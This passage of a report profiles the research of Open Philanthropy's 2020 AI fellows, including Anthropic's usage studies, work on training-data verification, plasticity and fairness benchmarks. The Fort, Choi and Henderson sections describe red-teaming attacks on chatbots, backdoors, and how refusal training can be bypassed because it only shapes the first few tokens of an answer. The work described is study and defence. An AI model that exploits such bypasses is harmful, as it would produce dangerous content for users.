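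In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy. Its privacy protection is harder to assess because it relies on a series of imperfect filters, with no mathematical guarantee that they will remove all information about individuals.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks. The first paper, by Kunal Handa, Tamkin and others, covered more than four million conversations. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The researchers classed 57 per cent of use as Claude helping a person with a task and 43 per cent as Claude doing it for them.

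These figures cover only one company's users, and the conversations don't show what people did with the answers. A person who asks Claude for a draft may rewrite all of it. Anthropic has since extended the index with reports on particular countries, including Canada. Anthropic's research page *Societal Impacts* also describes a 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 users spoke about their hopes and fears, which usage logs cannot capture.

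In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment on one possible drawback of using AI. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers and asked them to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without help, on what they had just done.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But people chose how to use it, so the more motivated may simply have asked more questions. The study was notable for coming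 from a company that sells coding assistants, but it was small, and the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it could not measure whether the gap would last.

### Stanislav Fort: from loss landscapes to software flaws

In his doctoral research, Fort studied how neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. Researchers picture this as moving downhill across a landscape with many valleys. In *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (2020), Fort and colleagues asked when during training a network settles on a valley.

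They stopped the training at various points, made two copies of the network, and trained both to the end, giving each the data in a different order. Then they measured the loss at points on a straight line between the two finished networks. If it stayed low all the way, the copies had ended in the same valley. Copies made at the start of training usually finished in different valleys, but copies made after two or three passes through the training data finished in the same one. Small differences at the start can therefore have lasting effects, while later ones matter much less. The paper came out about five months after the fellowship announcement and continued a line of research that Fort had begun by 2018.

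By 2022 Fort was publishing with Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) lists him alongside Perez and Catherine Olsson, who had helped select the class for Open Philanthropy. People wrote the attacks used in the study, and Anthropic released 38,961 of them for other researchers to use. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types did not. Fort's 2020 profile did not mention safety, so he is more likely than Perez to have changed direction after the award. However, Anthropic was hiring many deep learning researchers at the time and might have attracted him without the award.

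AISLE has had its most visible success with OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. Many experts have examined its code, so new flaws are hard to find. In its security notice of 30 September 2025, OpenSSL described three flaws and credited Fort with reporting all of them. In its notice of 27 January 2026, it described twelve and credited AISLE's researchers with reporting all of them. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve high severity, because it could crash a program and might let an attacker take control of it. It rated another moderate and the other ten low.

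The notices confirm that the flaws were real and that AISLE reported them, but only the company's own account describes how the work was divided between the AI and Fort and his colleagues. The confirmation is still valuable because AI makes it easy to produce false reports. Also in January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, ended their cash rewards for finding flaws after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many written with AI.

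### The funder's ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy has had close ties to Anthropic since the company began. In 2017 it disclosed that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario was one of its technical advisers. The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic in 2021, with Daniela as president and Dario as chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first funding round that year. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

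Open Philanthropy staff have also moved to Anthropic. Olsson was co-writing Anthropic's research papers by the end of 2021, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that, after nearly seven years at the funder, he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

Anthropic did not exist when Open Philanthropy chose the 2020 class, so the funder cannot have picked these three fellows to staff it. The personal connections may have made it easier for them to join later, but there is no public evidence of this. Perez and Tamkin had strong publication records and would probably have had offers from several laboratories.

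The ties matter more in judging whether the fellowship succeeded. Open Philanthropy's main donor had a financial interest in Anthropic, and some of Open Philanthropy's senior staff had personal interests in the company, so the funder's approval of these careers would be weak evidence that they reduced the risks from AI.

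## Lyle, Coleman, Choi, Ding, Liu and Henderson: research and later work

Clare Lyle joined Google DeepMind, Dami Choi joined a nonprofit research lab, and Cody Coleman started a company. Leqi Liu and Peter Henderson became professors, and Frances Ding moved from research on fairness to models of proteins. Choi's and Henderson's work is the most clearly connected to large-scale risks from AI. The others have mostly worked on machine learning in general or on how it affects people today.

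### Clare Lyle: networks that stop learning

Developers usually train a neural network on a fixed dataset. But some systems have to keep learning while the data changes, such as a game-playing agent that reaches new situations as it improves. After long training of this kind, a network can become worse at learning new things than a new network with random parameters. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which new training erases what the network learned earlier.

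In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) demonstrated the effect with 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave a network an arbitrary target number for each image, trained it for a fixed time, then changed all the targets and kept training the same network. Over 30 rounds, small networks became worse at fitting new targets, but networks with about a million parameters, far more than the task needed, did not.

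To measure the effect, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, used this definition:

plasticity = b − average final loss

They start from the network's current parameters, train it briefly on each of many possible new tasks, and average the final losses. They subtract this average from b, the loss of a simple baseline, so a more adaptable network scores higher. In their tests, no single property, such as large parameters or inactive units, could explain every case.

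A year later, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) identified several causes that act independently. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its inputs, and if the total is negative, it outputs zero. If training pushes the total below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero and can no longer learn. If the total is always positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, which leaves the network less able to represent complicated patterns. Parameters also tend to grow during training, so an update of the same size changes the network's behaviour less. Training a network to predict very large numbers also reduces its plasticity.

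Fixing one cause leaves the others in place, so the researchers combined two standard techniques. Layer normalisation rescales the totals in each layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and weight decay continually pulls the parameters towards zero. Networks trained with both tended to become more accurate over a sequence of 20 image-labelling tasks. In game-playing agents, weight decay interfered with learning, and normalisation alone brought modest gains.

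It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Learning eventually slowed for every model. The decline began after the first cycle for the smallest model, but only after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters.

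These models already used weight decay and a form of layer normalisation, so Lyle's remedy may not be enough for very long training. However, the models were tiny by commercial standards, and few developers switch abruptly from one language to another. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports less loss of plasticity when tasks change gradually, as Lyle and colleagues had already seen with image labels. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some loss of plasticity even without switching. More weight decay may still help language models adapt to later training, according to the Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*.

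Lyle's newer work examines how networks replace patterns they learned early on. In some networks, doubling every parameter leaves the output unchanged but makes each step of ordinary gradient descent count for a quarter as much. The effective learning rate is therefore

η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the chosen step size and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, found that raising this rate again during training helped networks discard early patterns that had become a hindrance. The increase has to be temporary, because large steps prevent fine adjustments.

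All this is general machine learning research, only indirectly connected to catastrophic risk. Systems that can keep learning would probably be more capable, which may or may not make them safer.

The 2022 paper acknowledges the fellowship. Lyle was at Oxford from 2018 to 2023, according to *Clare Lyle*, a page by her research group, OATML. Rhodes Scholarships usually last two or three years, so the fellowship may have paid for the later part of her doctorate. On her website, Lyle says she is a research scientist at DeepMind. The fellowship probably did not lead her there, because she had already published a paper in 2019 with Will Dabney, one of her DeepMind co-authors in 2022, according to ML Anthology's *Lyle, Clare*.

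### Cody Coleman: letting a small model choose the data

In active learning, developers train a model on a few labelled examples, ask people to label the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and train again. This reduces the labelling needed, but retraining a large model every time takes a lot of computation. In *Selection via Proxy* (2019), Coleman and his colleagues used a smaller model to choose the examples, then trained the large model on those examples. The smaller model made more mistakes, but its uncertainty was still useful for choosing examples. Selection became about ten times faster, and the final error was often within 0.1 per cent of the usual method's.

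The same approach can shrink a dataset that people have already labelled. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Coleman and his colleagues removed up to half of the images without making the large model less accurate. The whole process was only 1.6 times faster, roughly as expected, because training on half the data takes half the time and the small model adds as much as a tenth of the original time. CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy benchmark, so removing half of another dataset may reduce accuracy.

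This paper came out eleven months before the award. Coleman and others extended the work to a collection of 10 billion images in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, which they posted within weeks of the announcement. Their method checked only the images most similar to the ones people had already labelled, which cut the computation needed for selection by a factor of up to a thousand.

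In 2021 Coleman founded Coactive AI with Will Gaviria Rojas and became its chief executive. The company sells software for searching and organising images and video, work close to his earlier research. That research makes machine learning cheaper for everyone, including people who might misuse it, and does not directly address catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy knew his interests when it chose him, and there is little sign that the award changed them.

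### Dami Choi: checking what a model learned from

A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model on dangerous material, or whether a country has kept to an agreed limit on training. At present it would mostly have to take the developer's word. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outside verifier to check. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then looks for signs that this record is false:

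1. **The starting point and the order of the data.** A hash function turns the whole dataset into a short fingerprint, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Changing a single character produces a completely different order. A developer therefore cannot easily work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced it.
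2. **Traces of memory.** Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier samples passages from each stage and checks that the improvement appears at the right checkpoint. This exposes invented checkpoints and data that the developer only claims to have used.
3. **Repeating part of the training.** If a stage looks suspicious, the verifier runs it again and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

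Choi and her co-authors tested these checks mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The checks detected two known ways of faking a record: joining two training runs together, and filling the gap between them with artificial checkpoints.

Hidden data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for passages it does not know about. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to a single stage of training on web pages. The model's parameters moved further than usual at that stage, so the verifier could tell where to repeat the training. But the verifier could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stages, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. It can also miss small direct changes to the parameters.

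The first two checks add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training, not counting any training that is repeated. The GPT-2 run had 18 stages, so repeating one would add about another 5.6 per cent. The verifier would also need suitable hardware and access to the company's secrets. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist in advance. This limitation has become more serious since 2023, as developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

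Even so, few papers by the 2020 class fit the funder's purpose so well. Choi's 2020 profile was about faster and more reliable training, while this paper is about dangerous capabilities and agreements between countries. It acknowledges Open Philanthropy fellowships for both Choi and Yonadav Shavit, who was in a different class, and builds on a broader framework Shavit had published earlier that year. This is better evidence of a useful community than the thanks to Tamkin in the MMLU paper, although Choi and Shavit might have met anyway. Choi also had a Canadian government scholarship, so the award was not her only income.

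Choi has since worked at Transluce on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes Transluce as a nonprofit lab and Steinhardt as its founder and chief executive. Steinhardt advised both Hendrycks and Ding. Transluce said in its launch letter that it wanted to build open technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest.

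In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one AI system to explain another. The first part of the system turns the other model's internal activity into a short list of concepts. The second part answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list, which people can read to see what an answer was based on. The system could detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards and hints that the model had secretly used. A correct prediction does not prove that the listed concepts caused the behaviour, but such a tool could help where a model's written reasoning is incomplete.

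### Frances Ding: replacing a fairness benchmark

Researchers who study whether algorithms treat groups fairly have long relied on a dataset called Adult. According to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), it contains 48,842 records from a 1994 census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and her colleagues reconstructed a larger version of the data and found that the income threshold distorted the results. About 76 per cent of people overall earned less than $50,000, compared with 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women. A model could therefore be accurate for these two groups by predicting a low income for almost everyone in them. A standard model was about 85 per cent accurate overall and more than 91 per cent accurate for each of the two groups, but this higher accuracy is little evidence that it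 treated them fairly.

The replacement uses newer census surveys from every state and several years. Its five tasks cover income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, and researchers can choose their own income threshold. Ding and her colleagues found that the gaps between groups varied greatly from state to state, as did the effect of methods meant to reduce them. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, so a model that a company had found fair in California might not be fair in Texas. Across years, the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy.

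*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) used three of the new tasks but also kept the old Adult dataset, because Adult was still one of the field's standard tests. A flawed benchmark can stay in use long after its faults are well known, because researchers need to compare their results with earlier ones.

This work concerns present harms, in line with the interests Ding stated in 2020. She later applied a similar idea to biology, the subject of her first degree. In *Protein Language Models Are Biased by Unequal Sequence Sampling Across the Tree of Life* (2024), she and Steinhardt found that models trained on protein databases give higher scores to proteins from well-studied species. Scientists who use these scores to design new proteins can end up with worse designs.

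### Leqi Liu: preferences that change

Recommendation systems learn what people like from what they choose or how they rate it. Many of them treat a person's tastes as fixed, although even a favourite song becomes tiresome after enough repetition. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), by Liu and colleagues, gives a simple model of this. Leaving out random variation, it has two rules:

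satiation next time = γ × (satiation now + 1 if the system plays the song, or + 0 if it does not)

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

b is how much the listener enjoys the song when it is fresh, λ is how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how slowly satiation fades.

If b is 10, λ is 4 and γ is 0.5, the first play gives an enjoyment of 10, the second 8 and the third 7, and further repetition brings it down towards 6. If the system plays something else after the first play, enjoyment of the song recovers to 9. Suppose there is also a second song that is the same except that its b is 9. Alternating between the two gives an average enjoyment that settles at about 8.2, compared with 6 from repeating the first song.

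In a real system these numbers are unknown, so Liu and her colleagues' algorithm first plays each item repeatedly to estimate them and then plans a sequence. Planning matters because the item that is most enjoyable now may be worth saving for later. But if all the items behave identically and there is no random variation, choosing the most enjoyable one each time is optimal.

The model assumes that satiation follows the same simple rule throughout, but real tastes may not. Liu and others later tested the usual assumption that preferences stay fixed during use. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), they recommended comics to paid volunteers and found that this assumption did not hold.

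Companies often train chatbots on ratings pooled from many people, which can average out real disagreements. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), by Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu, describes a method that trains a chatbot together with a separate representation of each user. This is alignment in the sense of giving people what they want. It does not address a system that works against its users, and a chatbot that adapts closely to each person might also flatter them more effectively.

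Liu is now an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. The bandit paper came out six months after the award and followed the research interests in her 2020 profile, so the fellowship seems to have supported her existing direction.

### Peter Henderson: safety beyond the first few words

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which Henderson wrote with Xiangyu Qi and others, found that this training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A model bases each token on the ones before it, so an answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

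The researchers used models without safety training to show how much depends on the opening words of an answer. A version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 69 per cent of the test requests, but to only about 2 per cent when the researchers began its answers with a short apology and refusal. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it has taught a model little more than how to begin. If a deliberate attack or later training on new data gets the model past the opening, there may be little else to prevent a harmful answer.

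Henderson and his colleagues tried two fixes. The first trained the model on answers that start badly and then turn into a refusal, so that it learned to recover. The second limited how much the first few tokens could change when a customer trained the model further for a new purpose, which protected the existing refusals without making them deeper. Both made the models harder to misuse in tests, but the researchers noted that safety may have other kinds of depth besides position in the answer.

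*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) followed up the first idea by training models in stages. The researchers measured how strongly training had suppressed unsafe text at each position in 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with a standard method and 9.0 with the staged method. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of an answer.

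This research is relevant to catastrophic risk because companies rely on the same kind of training to stop chatbots from helping people build weapons. It came out after Henderson left Stanford for Princeton, where he is an assistant professor, so the fellowship did not pay for it directly.

But Henderson's interest in preventing misuse had begun during the award. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which he wrote with others at Stanford, proposed training freely available models so that they would be hard to adapt to harmful tasks. In a small experiment, the researchers largely prevented a language model from learning to identify a person's gender while preserving the model's ability to identify their profession.

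Henderson has also continued the work on law that his 2020 profile mentioned. For *Pile of Law* (2022), he and his colleagues collected 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, regulations and other legal text. Developers have to decide what private or offensive material to remove before training a model, and courts have long faced similar decisions. Courts may replace a child's name with initials, for example, but leave other names public. Henderson and his colleagues suggested that developers could learn from such rules, and that models could learn some of them from the documents themselves. However, legal rules differ between countries, and courts did not write theirs for AI training.

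Henderson's profile did not mention misuse or safeguards, so he may be one of the fellows who moved towards safety after the award. But many researchers, including many Open Philanthropy had never funded, took up these subjects in 2022 and 2023 as language models became more capable and easier to obtain.
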